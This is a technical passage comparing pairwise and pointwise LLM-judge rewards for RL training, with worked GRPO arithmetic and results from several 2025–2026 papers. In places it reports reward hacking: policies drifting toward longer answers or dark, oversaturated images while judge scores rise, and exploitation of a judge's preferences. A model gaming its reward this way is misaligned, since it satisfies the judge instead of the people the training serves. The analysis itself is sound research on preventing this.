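One way to restore a measure of progress is to compare the policy's answers with a fixed set of answers. *Tournament Style RL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, first collects and ranks a small set of reference answers of varying quality. During training, the judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the answer's reward is the share of those comparisons it wins.

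Suppose the four references for a prompt have qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the judge makes no mistakes. Early in training, the policy writes answers with qualities of 1, 3, 3 and 5, which earn rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Later it writes answers with qualities of 5, 7, 7 and 9, which earn 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.75, whereas a round robin would average 0.5 both times. The advantages are the same in both groups, so the references help the trainer see progress without changing what the policy learns from these groups.

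Reference answers change what the policy learns from groups of similar answers. For example, if answers with qualities of 4.5, 5 and 5.5 each beat two references and lose to two, they receive the same reward. This avoids inventing distinctions, but it also hides real ones, much as a coarse pointwise scale does. If all of the policy's answers to a prompt beat the best reference, they all earn a reward of 1 and training on that prompt stops.

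*Tournament Style RL* reports that fixed references make the reward much less sensitive to the judge's occasional mistakes. With four references, one wrong verdict changes an answer's reward by a quarter, which is small compared with the full range of rewards. But if all eight answers in a group would otherwise tie, GRPO turns one mistaken win into an advantage of 2.65. Adding references would make each error smaller, but the advantage in this case would still be 2.65. It would also require more judge calls, and eight answers with four references already take 32, compared with 28 for a round robin.

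According to the paper's summary for general readers, the method clearly outperformed existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed. Their agreement rules out the simplest form of judge exploitation.

The references have to suit the policy's level. *Writing-RL* (2025) trained a policy on long-form writing by comparing its answers with references, and found that reference quality was critical because it determines how hard it is to earn a positive reward. It concluded that a static set of references is fundamentally limited because it can't adapt as the policy improves.

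*RankBuffer* (2026) tested references that adapt. For each of 1,000 prompts, it keeps an ordered set of reference answers, starting with four from Nectar, a public collection of ranked answers.

1. The judge reads the references in order along with one new answer, and places the answer below the worst reference, above the best, or in a gap between two of them. This takes one call per answer.
2. If several answers land in the same place, one listwise call ranks them.
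3. The complete ranking becomes evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1.
4. Some of the new answers become references. An answer outside the current range extends it, and a gap that receives three or more answers gains a middle one. References drop out when no answers land near them for long enough.

The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the judge was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Four passes over the prompts took 36,900 judge calls, or about nine per group of eight. The table shows the average score over four chat and writing benchmarks.

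| Source of the first references | References updated throughout | References frozen after the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 57.3 | 55.0 |
| The policy's own early answers | 55.3 | 56.5 |

Updating helped when the references came from Nectar and hurt when they came from the policy. Two more versions, in which a language model chose the references, scored 56.6 and 55.0. The differences are only one or two points and go in both directions, so there is little reason to think either approach is better, at least over 200 training steps. All of these runs scored higher than GRPO with pointwise rewards, which scored 53.1. But the same model supplied the rewards and evaluated the results, so some of the gain may come from learning that model's preferences.

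*RankBuffer* also doesn't put an absolute standard into the reward, because its third step discards each answer's position on the scale. Eight answers above the best reference earn the same set of rewards as eight below the worst. The references mainly make ranking more efficient, but they also provide a measure of progress. The average number of references per prompt grew from 4 to 7.5, and the additions mostly extended the top of the range or filled in its middle. The judge evidently rated many new answers above any it had judged before for the same prompts.

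### Mixing scores with comparisons

A more direct approach is to add a pointwise score to the win rate. With s_i as the score, w_i as the win rate and λ as the weight on the score, the reward is

$$r_i = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i$$

Because round-robin win rates average one half, the group's average reward is λ times its average score, plus a constant. The trainer can therefore see progress again. But GRPO subtracts that average, which leaves

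$$r_i - \bar{r} = \lambda\,(s_i - \bar{s}) + (1-\lambda)\left(w_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The average score doesn't affect the advantages. A mixture can restore information about the size of the gaps between answers, but it still treats the best of eight bad answers like the best of eight good ones.

Even the gaps may barely register. In the first worked example, four answers had scores of 8, 8, 8 and 9 and win rates from 0 to 1. Dividing the scores by 10 and mixing them equally with the win rates gives these advantages:

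| Answer | Win rates alone | Equal mixture | Mixture after standardizing each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.34 | −1.29 | −1.02 |
| B | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.54 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| D | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.63 |

Although the mixture weights scores and win rates equally, the win rates almost entirely determine the result, because their standard deviation is 0.37 and that of the scores is only 0.04. Standardizing the two separately before adding them gives them equal influence. But it also enlarges a one-point difference in score that may be random, which is the original complaint about pointwise scores in GRPO.

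If the judge's pointwise scores are much noisier than its comparisons, giving both equal influence on the reward could easily be worse than using comparisons alone. If the scores are mostly reliable but often tie, it makes more sense to use comparisons only to break ties, much as NVIDIA did for *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

A weighted sum is not enough to make the overall level of a group's scores affect training. A trainer could skip every group whose average score falls below some minimum, so that the policy never learns to imitate the best of a bad set of responses. But the policy would then learn nothing from the prompts it handles worst, even though the best of several failed responses is sometimes worth learning from.

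### Comparing only answers with the same outcome

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained software agents to learn from their better failed attempts without ranking a failure above a success. An agent receives a bug report and a code repository, searches and edits the files over many steps, and produces a fix that a program tests. The tests supply the absolute standard, and comparisons only refine it. The researchers call the method Behavioral Self-Rewarding because the policy judges its own attempts.

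1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, and the tests sort them into passes and failures.
2. The policy compares pairs of attempts with the same outcome. Among failures, it looks for useful progress toward the bug, and it states whether its preference is slight, clear or strong. It reads the actions and their results but not the reasoning behind them.
3. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the verdicts into strengths, with stronger preferences counting more. Attempts close to the average get an adjustment of zero, and the rest get a value q_i between −1 and 1.
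4. The adjustment changes the test result by a limited amount:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 + a_1 q_i & \text{if attempt } i \text{ passes} \\ a_0 q_i & \text{if it fails} \end{cases} \qquad a_0 + a_1 < 1$$

Every pass receives a reward of at least 1 − a₁ and every failure receives at most a₀, so the condition on the right keeps every pass above every failure. In the main runs, a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0, so every pass received 1 and failures received between −0.15 and 0.15.

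This protects the order of the rewards but not the size of the advantages, which depends on the training algorithm. Suppose all eight attempts fail, with rewards of 0.15 for the best, −0.15 for the worst and 0 for the rest. GRPO would divide by the standard deviation, 0.075, and give the best failure an advantage of 2.0. A single pass among eight attempts, with all the failures at 0, would get 2.65, so the best failure would count about three-quarters as much as a real success. Wu and colleagues instead subtracted the average of the other seven rewards and didn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives the best failure 0.17 and the single pass 1. Anyone who used the method with standard GRPO would lose most of this gap between failures and successes.

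A failure can also receive a positive advantage in a group that contains a pass. If one attempt passes and the seven failures have the same adjustments as before, the best failure's reward of 0.15 is slightly above the other seven attempts' average of 0.12. Training then makes that failure a little more likely, whereas test results alone would have made it less likely.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after training on test results alone, then after training with the comparisons added.

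| Benchmark | 14B, 270 steps | 14B, 400 steps | 32B, 270 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 31.0 → 33.2 | 32.1 → 34.7 | 34.4 → 35.5 |
| SWE-bench-Live Lite | 7.1 → 8.7 | 6.3 → 8.1 | 7.7 → 8.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 7.1 → 7.9 | 6.7 → 8.2 | 4.9 → 5.6 |

All nine results improved, though by small amounts. On Terminal-Bench, with 89 tasks and three attempts at each, the gains were two to four more solved attempts out of 267. The comparisons added about 20 percent to the training time. Longer training without them doesn't seem to be a substitute, since the 14B policy solved more of SWE-bench Verified after 270 steps with comparisons than after 400 without.

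Random adjustments in the same range did not help the 14B policy, which scored 30.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so the content of the verdicts matters. Refining only the failures gave 33.2 percent, about the same as refining both outcomes (33.1 percent), while refining only the passes gave 32.0 percent. In this setting, most of the benefit came from identifying the best of the failed attempts, which a minimum score would have prevented.

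While comparing attempts, the judge could read the reference fix for the bug, which ordinary training doesn't use and the policy never saw while working. The gain may therefore come partly from this extra information, and the random control can't rule that out. The judge also agreed only modestly with a stronger model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 on a measure where guessing gives about 0.5, and it fell somewhat late in training.

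Wu and colleagues also tried having the policy grade each attempt against a rubric, and having it score all attempts that had the same outcome in one call. Neither clearly improved results in early experiments, so they didn't tune either method further. These results are weak evidence for pairwise judging, because the pairwise version received much more development. They suggest that combining rubric grades with rankings could be useful.

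Zhou and colleagues' *Reasoning Arena* is more conservative, comparing answers only when the verifier gives the whole group the same result. A failed answer therefore can't get a small positive advantage in a group that also contains a pass, but the failures in that group stay tied. HERO, by Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, is a related pointwise method that adds bounded scores from a reward model to a verifier's results. Separating answers by outcome therefore doesn't require comparisons, but it does require a trustworthy check, which essays lack. A program can check an essay's length or format, but this sets only a very low standard.

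### Training a pointwise judge on comparisons

The remaining approach trains the judge with comparisons, then has it score answers one at a time. *IRPM*, first posted as IRPO, starts from HelpSteer3, a collection of more than 40,000 pairs of answers with human preferences. The paper drops pairs with only a slight preference or very long inputs, leaving about 21,000.

For each pair, the judge evaluates each answer separately four times, writing a critique and giving a score from 0 to 10 each time. An evaluation of the preferred answer earns +1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is below the preferred answer's average score. GRPO then makes the successful critiques and scores more likely.

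Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9, averaging 7.5, and the rejected one gets 5, 6, 7 and 8, averaging 6.5. Each score for the preferred answer earns +1 if it is above the rejected answer's average, so only the 6 earns −1. Each score for the rejected answer earns +1 if it is below the preferred answer's average, so only the 8 earns −1. If people called the preferred answer "much better", a one-point margin raises the first threshold to 7.5 and lowers the second to 6.5, so the two 7s also earn −1.

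Another version of the reward used the size of the gap between scores, and training collapsed. The judge kept widening the gaps long after it had the order right, and GRPO's standardization reinforced this, pushing the scores toward the extremes. The reward of +1 or −1 is stable because a wider gap adds no reward once the score is on the correct side.

Training this way doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. If the judge adds one point to both answers in every pair for some prompt, its reward for each evaluation stays the same. Only the written scale in the judge's instructions, which describes what an 8 or a 4 should mean, discourages such a shift. The judge doesn't change once it is trained, so its average score on a fixed set of prompts can show progress. However, an 8 for a poem may not represent the same quality as an 8 for a report.

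*IRPM* reports that training a policy with its judge improved accuracy more than training with pairwise judges. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on WebInstruct, a collection of questions with known answers, and tested on part of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. With one score per answer, accuracy rose from 47.9 percent before training to 54.0 percent after, which was higher than with the pairwise judge RRM but not with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. With four scores per answer, accuracy reached 56.6 percent, higher than with either. Four scores per answer require 32 judge calls for a group of eight answers, the same number RRM uses to compare each answer with four others.

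This is closer than the unintended test in *Tournament-GRPO* to an equal-budget test of repeated scoring against comparisons, and repeated scoring did better. But the judges had different training data, so the format may not be the reason for the difference. Exam questions also have correct answers, which a judge can work out without seeing a second response. The result shows that a good pointwise judge can compete on reasoning problems, but it provides little evidence about essays.

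The pointwise judge took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. Training this judge took 22 additional hours but saved 61 hours of policy training.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains two models, both starting from Qwen3-8B. A generator writes a rubric for the prompt, and a judge checks a single answer against each criterion. Both first learn from examples, with GPT-5-mini supplying the labels for the judge. They then take turns learning from human preferences.

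The judge evaluates both answers in a pair several times while the rubric generator stays fixed. As in *IRPM*, each evaluation earns a reward if its score falls on the correct side of the other answer's average. Then the judge stays fixed while the generator writes several rubrics. A rubric earns a reward if it leads the judge to score the preferred answer higher, with a penalty for length and repetition.

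Using the average makes the judge's reward less noisy. If the preferred answer is better by d and each score has noise σ, an evaluation lands on the correct side of an average of n scores with probability

$$P(\text{correct side}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

For n = 1, this is the earlier formula for two single scores. With answers 0.02 apart and noise of 0.03, it gives 68 percent for one opposing score, 72 percent for four, and at most 75 percent however many are averaged. The limit remains because averaging the opposing scores doesn't reduce the noise in the single score they are compared with.

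The judge's criterion scores are also finer than yes or no. Jiang and colleagues subtract the judge's probability of "false" from its probability of "true", so two answers that satisfy the same criteria can still receive different totals. On one instruction-following benchmark, this put 98 of 140 previously tied pairs in the right order, compared with 63 when random numbers replaced the probabilities. On another, it ordered 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 for random numbers. The judge's confidence therefore helped break ties on the first benchmark but apparently not on the second. Jiang and colleagues emphasize that random numbers made many correct verdicts wrong, but that only shows the harm of randomizing every pair instead of just the tied ones.

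Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and several judges. The table shows accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, and win rates on AlpacaEval, both in percent.

| Judge | IFEval, strict, per prompt | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| RM-R1 | 73.6 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
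| Rubric-ARROW after learning from examples only | 74.5 | 51.4 | 44.9 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 76.2 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

The policy trained with RM-R1, a pairwise judge, won slightly more often on AlpacaEval but did much worse than its competition after adjustment for length, so its answers were presumably longer. This fits the evidence that comparisons can amplify a preference for wordiness, but the judges differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to the pairwise format.

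Rubric-ARROW took 28 seconds to process 100 samples, compared with 171 to 382 seconds for RM-R1 and RRM. Those slower times come from an earlier paper, so different hardware may explain part of the gap.

### Format or training?

If training lets a pointwise judge match a pairwise one, some of the usual gap between them can't come from the format itself. Combining the two papers gives a rough estimate of how much. The figures below are average accuracies in percent, over ten measures for the first four rows and over two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, for the last, so the two groups can't be compared with each other.

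| Judge | Training on preferences | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (rubrics) and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (verdicts) | None, prompted only | 71.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None, prompted only | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARROW, examples only | – | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARROW, complete | – | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | The same 21,000 pairs for both formats | 77.7 | 77.1 |

The 29-point gap in the first row is the largest but the least informative. On one of the ten measures, which is made up of pairs, the pointwise version was right only 26 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Its scores probably tied very often, with ties counted as errors. Finer scores would recover many of those pairs without any pairwise comparison.

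Before training, the choice between pairwise and pointwise judging made a 1.6-point difference for Qwen3-8B. Training raised the pointwise judge's score by 15.8 points. Learning from examples and the finer scoring together added 12 of those points, and reinforcement learning added the other 3.8. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a pairwise judge in the same way, so a trained pairwise judge might again have scored higher.

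The last row fills that gap by using the same model and data in both formats, and the average scores differ by only 0.6 points. The differences are larger on two individual benchmarks, but in opposite directions. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle changes in content, the pairwise judge scored 84.3 and the pointwise judge 79.6. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge led 74.6 to 71.1. RM-Bench has about 4,000 examples and JudgeBench only 350, so the pairwise judge's lead is the more reliable of the two.

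The lead that remained after training almost disappears when the pointwise judge scores each answer twice and averages the results, which raises its RM-Bench score to 84.0. Repeating the scores also cuts the share of tied pairs from 8.2 to 2.3 percent across the benchmarks in *IRPM*. Scoring each answer in a group of eight twice takes 16 calls, compared with 28 for a round robin.

These results suggest that a judge's training matters much more than its format, at least for pairs like those in the benchmarks. The same may not hold in reinforcement learning, where the answers come from a single policy that keeps changing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* likewise distinguishes a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human-written stories from its accuracy on the policy's own stories. A pointwise judge trained on 21,000 human preferences could match a pairwise judge on the human-written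 stories and still be worse at separating eight similar answers late in a training run.

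## What training runs show when the reward format changes

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs only roughly predicts how well it trains a policy. Training the same policy with different reward formats is a more direct test. Several teams have done this, but in each case something else changed along with the format. Switching from scores to comparisons usually means that the judge sees a second answer and that the reward becomes a win rate or a rank instead of a score. Either change could explain a better policy, as could the extra judge calls that comparisons usually require.

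### Comparing without ranking

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, researchers at Meta tested several reward formats with RLLM, their method of using a language model as the reward model. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, with eight answers per prompt. The judge was the same model, with no extra training for judging. It read the answers alone, in pairs or in threes, and gave each one a score rather than a rank. An answer's reward was its score, or the average if it had several.

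The table shows win rates in percent, and its call counts are for a group of eight. For all pairs, the table lists twice as many calls as the paper does, because the paper describes the judge reading every pair in both orders. The count for triplets assumes the judge reads each triplet in only one order.

| Reward format | Judge calls | Scores per answer | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
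|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 1 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| One random anchor | 14 | 2 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 14 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All triplets | 56 | 21 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Training with all-pairs comparison beat training with pointwise scoring on every measure. The gap is clearest on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, where the published margins of error are at most ±1 point. On creative writing, the margins are as large as ±1.8 points, and the four trained policies' scores are too close to tell apart. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of just under two points, and the 3.8-point lead of all-pairs comparison over pointwise scoring is suggestive but not conclusive.

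The anchor format is a useful check because it costs less than twice as much as pointwise scoring. Its policy beat the pointwise policy by only 0.9 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval and trailed it by 3.4 points without the adjustment. The adjustment lowered the pointwise policy's win rate by 6.1 points and the anchor policy's by only 1.8, so the pointwise policy had probably learned to write longer answers. The all-pairs policy also lost 5.3 points to the adjustment, so comparing answers evidently doesn't prevent a drift toward length, though these results don't suggest that it makes the drift worse.

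The formats also differ in how many scores they average. With all pairs, each answer gets 14 scores instead of one, which would reduce independent noise by a factor of 3.7 even if seeing a second answer didn't help the judge. On the difficult prompts, results rise with the number of scores per answer. On the other three measures, triplets did slightly worse than pairs despite giving each answer more scores, so averaging can't fully explain the results. A fairer comparison would score every answer alone seven times, using the same 56 calls as all pairs, but there is no such run. In the nearest available test, *IRPM*'s pointwise judge did better than two pairwise judges once it averaged four scores per answer.

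Using conventional reward models as pointwise judges closed the gap on some measures but not on all three, while all pairs and triplets did well on all three. The same researchers trained the policy with two such models, each with 8 billion parameters. With Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores each answer once, the policy reached 43.0 percent on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, nearly the same as with all pairs, but only 6.0 on the difficult prompts and 8.4 on creative writing. With Athene, it reached 15.8 on creative writing, the best result of any run in this setting, but just 38.0 on AlpacaEval. When the researchers trained and tested the policy without letting it reason before answering, comparing all pairs beat both reward models on every measure, with 41.4 percent on length-adjusted AlpacaEval against 37.7 for Athene and 34.9 for Skywork.

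This is decent evidence that a small, untrained judge produces better rewards when it compares all pairs than when it scores each answer once, but weak evidence that comparing is a better use of 56 calls.

### How much of a tournament's lead is chance

In their training runs on research reports, Yang and colleagues changed what the judge sees and the kind of reward at the same time. They compared tournaments against a round robin and five pointwise methods. Some pointwise methods asked the judge for one overall score, and others for a separate score on each rubric item. They also used two variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO omits division by the standard deviation, and GDPO standardizes the parts of the reward separately before adding them.

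The table shows overall scores on Deep Research Bench. The last two rows combine the ten tournament settings that Yang and colleagues tried. These settings differ in the number of tournaments and in whether the judge reads two or four answers at a time.

| Reward | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.1 | – |
| Overall score, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
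| Overall score, Dr. GRPO | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Score per rubric item, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Score per rubric item, Dr. GRPO | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Score per rubric item, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Round robin | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, worst and best setting | 41.2 to 52.3 | 46.0 to 55.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, which is the best tournament's 55.09 minus the round robin's 50.57. But GDPO, a pointwise method, was slightly stronger than the round robin at 50.71, so the margin is 4.38. The correction is small, but it matters because it shows that after two passes, scoring answers separately had caught up with comparing every pair.

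GDPO's result also suggests that the other pointwise methods may have done poorly for a reason that has little to do with the judge. Every reward in these runs included a component for following the required output format. Suppose seven of eight answers follow it, so that the format component has a standard deviation of 0.33, while the judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of only 0.05. After GRPO standardizes the sum, the format component almost entirely determines the advantages. Win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so they keep roughly half of the influence. GDPO also keeps the format component from dominating, because it standardizes the judge's scores separately. The weighting can't fully explain the poor results, because the format component cancels once all eight answers follow the format, and GDPO was no better than ordinary GRPO after the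 first pass. Still, when a judge's scores vary little, trainers should probably fix the weighting before spending extra compute on pairwise comparisons.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation didn't help here. Dr. GRPO scored below GRPO in three of the four matching results.

The tournaments' lead over the round robin could easily be luck. Each result comes from a single training run, and for their headline result Yang and colleagues compare the best of ten tournament runs, each with different settings, with one run of each baseline. The ten scores have a standard deviation of 3.9 points after one pass and 3.1 after two. If they varied only by chance, the best of ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 53.2 after the first pass and 56.6 after the second. The actual best scores were lower, at 52.3 and 55.1. Averaged over all ten settings,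 tournaments beat the round robin by only 0.9 points after the first pass and 1.2 after the second.

The settings that did well after one pass did not tend to do well after two, although they should have if some settings really were better than others. Across the ten settings, the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.01. Eight tournaments with four answers per call gave the worst score after the first pass and the best after the second.

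Qwen2.5-72B both supplied the rewards and graded the reports, so the results could depend on the evaluator. When a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, graded the policies from the first checkpoint, the pointwise policies scored between 24.2 and 33.5, the round robin 35.5, and four tournament settings between 38.6 and 43.1. The advantage of comparing reports therefore doesn't come only from learning one judge's preferences.

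However, training with three tournaments dropped from first to third of the four tournament settings, and training with four rose from third to first. Among the pointwise methods, GRPO with a score per rubric item fell from best to worst. Repeating this evaluation three times gave standard deviations of at most 0.1 points. These show that the evaluator is repeatable, but they don't measure how much the scores would change if the policies were trained again.

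Repeating the experiment with other models gave more convincing evidence. One set of runs used a 3-billion-parameter policy, and another used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the training judge. Each set had four tournament runs, and all of them beat both of the set's pointwise GRPO runs at both checkpoints. After the second pass, the small policy scored 45.9 to 48.9 with tournaments and at most 41.7 with pointwise GRPO. With the other judge, the scores were 49.3 to 55.8 with tournaments and at most 47.7 with pointwise GRPO. Results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance. But neither set includes GDPO or a round robin, so the runs don't show whether tournaments also beat a stronger pointwise reward than ordinary GRPO's.

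On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the order was similar but the differences were much smaller. The pointwise policies scored 48.2 to 50.6, the round robin 51.7, and the tournaments 51.1 to 52.5.

### When the judge also sees more of the work

The largest reported gains come from *ArenaRL*. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on examples of each task, then trained it with seeded elimination or with pointwise scores. The pointwise runs used GRPO or GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights the update by whole answers instead of single tokens. Qwen3-Max was the training judge.

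Travel and research results are win rates in percent against reference answers from a commercial model. Writing results are average scores out of 100 on three public benchmarks.

| Training | Travel planning | Research | Valid research answers | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO with pointwise scores | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21% | 73.0 |
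| Seeded elimination | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% | 80.3 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the weakness of pointwise scores, and say that the baselines used the same judge models and rubrics. But the tournament judge read the whole trajectory, including the policy's reasoning and tool calls, while the pointwise judge read only the final answer. The pointwise judge might have given better scores if it had seen the rest. The tournaments also used about four times as many judge calls, 60 for a group of 16 answers.

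The difference in what the judge saw matters most for the research task, where many attempts never produced an answer because the policy searched and read until it ran out of context. This happened more often after pointwise training than before it, and only 17 of GRPO's 100 test cases ended in a valid answer. A judge that reads the tool calls can reward efficient searching, whereas a judge that reads only the answer cannot do so directly. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the increase to a bias toward length in the pointwise scores. Both explanations are plausible, and a pointwise run whose judge read the whole trajectory would have helped to distinguish them.

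The research win rates also exclude cases without an answer. GRPO's 25.2 percent is about four wins among 17 answers. If a missing answer counts as a loss, GRPO won about 4 percent of the test cases, GSPO and fine-tuning alone about 5 percent each, and seeded elimination about 64 percent. By that measure, the pointwise runs did no better than fine-tuning alone, and seeded elimination looks even better than in the table, with much of its lead coming from finishing the task more often.

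The final evaluation may favor the tournaments too, because it also covers the trajectory. Two of the seven research criteria are the quality of the initial plan and the use of tools, which only the tournament judge saw in training. If this were the main reason for the gap, the tournaments' lead should be much larger on those two criteria. It was 42 points on both and 31 to 50 points on the other five. The largest lead was on clarity, which a judge can assess from the answer alone. So the evaluation criteria probably don't explain much of the gap, although each of these figures is very rough because GRPO had only 17 valid answers.

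Writing is the fairest of the three tests because there were no tool calls for the judge to see and the benchmarks scored the texts instead of comparing them. The judge may still have read the policy's reasoning, though. Seeded elimination beat GRPO by 6.5 to 8.9 points in all six domains of WritingBench and by 8.9 points on summarization. Both scored 79.1 on open-ended questions, a tie that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the limits of the model's knowledge.

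The pointwise runs learned surprisingly little. GRPO gained nothing on travel planning and 1.4 points on writing, although pointwise judges produced clear gains in many of the other training runs described earlier. Zhang and colleagues would attribute this to score compression, but the baselines may also have been poorly tuned, in which case better tuning would shrink the gap. In a smaller version of the travel experiment, *ArenaRL* reached 20.8 percent with groups of only two answers, compared with 32.5 percent for groups of eight and 41.8 percent for groups of 16. In a group of two, GRPO turns any difference in reward into advantages of 1 and −1, so the size of the difference doesn't matter, and one format can beat the other only if its judge picks the better answer more often. A pointwise run with groups of two would therefore have tested the judge directly and used little compute.

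Zhang and colleagues also report results from the mapping service Amap, where an unnamed business measure for complex travel requests rose from 69 to 80 percent. They don't report a pointwise run on the same data, so the result shows that the method is useful in practice but not whether the reward format contributed to the gain.

### Ranking without comparing

A trainer can convert pointwise scores into ranks or win rates without having the judge compare responses. If this worked as well as a tournament, pairwise comparisons would be unnecessary.

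Choi and colleagues tried this with GOPO, which keeps the order of a reward model's scores and discards their size. At the end of training, GOPO policies won 54 percent of comparisons with GRPO policies, as judged by GPT-5 and averaged over three model sizes, two tasks and three sampling temperatures. The gains were most consistent for the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, which won 52 to 61 percent of comparisons on summarization and 46 to 59 percent on chat across all checkpoints and temperatures. GOPO policies stopped roughly halfway through training were nearly even with the finished GRPO policies, with win rates of 50 to 53 percent.

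GOPO's updates are larger than GRPO's, so at any given step the rank-trained policy has usually moved further from its starting point. Comparing the policies at equal distance from the start, rather than at equal steps, would be fairer and might remove some of GOPO's advantage. *ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO* don't have this problem because they standardize their rewards after ranking.

Wang and colleagues ran a more informative test in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, with groups of eight images per prompt and three kinds of reward:

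1. the scores from UnifiedReward, a model that rates one image at a time;
2. win rates calculated from those same scores, so that an image "beats" every image with a lower score;
3. win rates from UnifiedReward-Think, a model that looks at two images and picks the better one.

UniGenBench and GenEval test how well the images match their prompts. The aesthetic score comes from a separate model that was not used in training.

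| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.3 | 62.9 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| Scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

Turning scores into win rates raised the UniGenBench result by 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise model, UnifiedReward-Think, raised it by another 5.1. On GenEval, the two steps added 0.9 and 2.4 points. Using win rates accounts for roughly an eighth of the total gain on UniGenBench and a quarter on GenEval. The rest can't all be attributed to pairwise comparison, because UnifiedReward-Think also reasons before it decides and was trained differently. A pointwise version of that model would have been a better control.

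Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the switch to relative rewards the key stabilizing factor, and their claim is reasonable for reward hacking, because converting the scores into win rates removed much of the drift toward dark images. The evidence for this is mostly visual. The drift hardly shows in the benchmark results, since the drifting policy still scored higher than the original model on everything in the table. Training with a second reward model, HPSv2, did lower a benchmark score. The images became severely oversaturated from about step 160 while HPSv2's scores kept rising, and the resulting policy scored 58.8 on UniGenBench, below the untrained model's 61.3.

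Although win rates come from the same flawed scores, they may help because ranking limits the effect of outliers. If one unusually dark image gets a much higher score than seven similar ones, its advantage can approach 2.65. With eight evenly spaced win rates, the best image's advantage is 1.53 however far ahead its score is. The policy still moves toward dark images, but more slowly. This explanation is more likely than the one Wang and colleagues give, which is the small standard deviation that GRPO divides by, because GRPO also standardizes the win rates, so the overall size of the update is the same in both cases.

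In the table, the policy trained on win rates ended up with a higher UnifiedReward score (3.20) than the policy trained to maximize that score (3.14). In GOPO, the rank-trained policies also scored higher on the reward model than the GRPO policies did. The size of a score gap may be so unreliable that a policy learns faster without it.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10 percent of the pairwise verdicts at random. The UniGenBench result fell only from 69.5 to 67.9, which they take as evidence that the method tolerates noise. It does, but the test is an easy one. If an answer's true win rate is w, random reversals change its expected win rate to

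$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8\,w$$

GRPO cancels both the added constant and the factor of 0.8, so on average the advantages keep their relative sizes. Only the extra randomness does harm. GRPO doesn't remove the errors of a judge that wrongly favors dark images or long essays.

These results suggest that ranking alone brings a modest gain and some protection against reward hacking, without extra judge calls. The gain is much smaller than those in *ArenaRL*, but neither that paper nor *Tournament-GRPO* includes a run with ranked pointwise scores. Such a run would show how much of their improvement depends on showing the judge a second answer. Ties would limit the effect of ranking, since a judge that gives six of eight answers the same score leaves little to rank.

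### When the final test is itself a comparison

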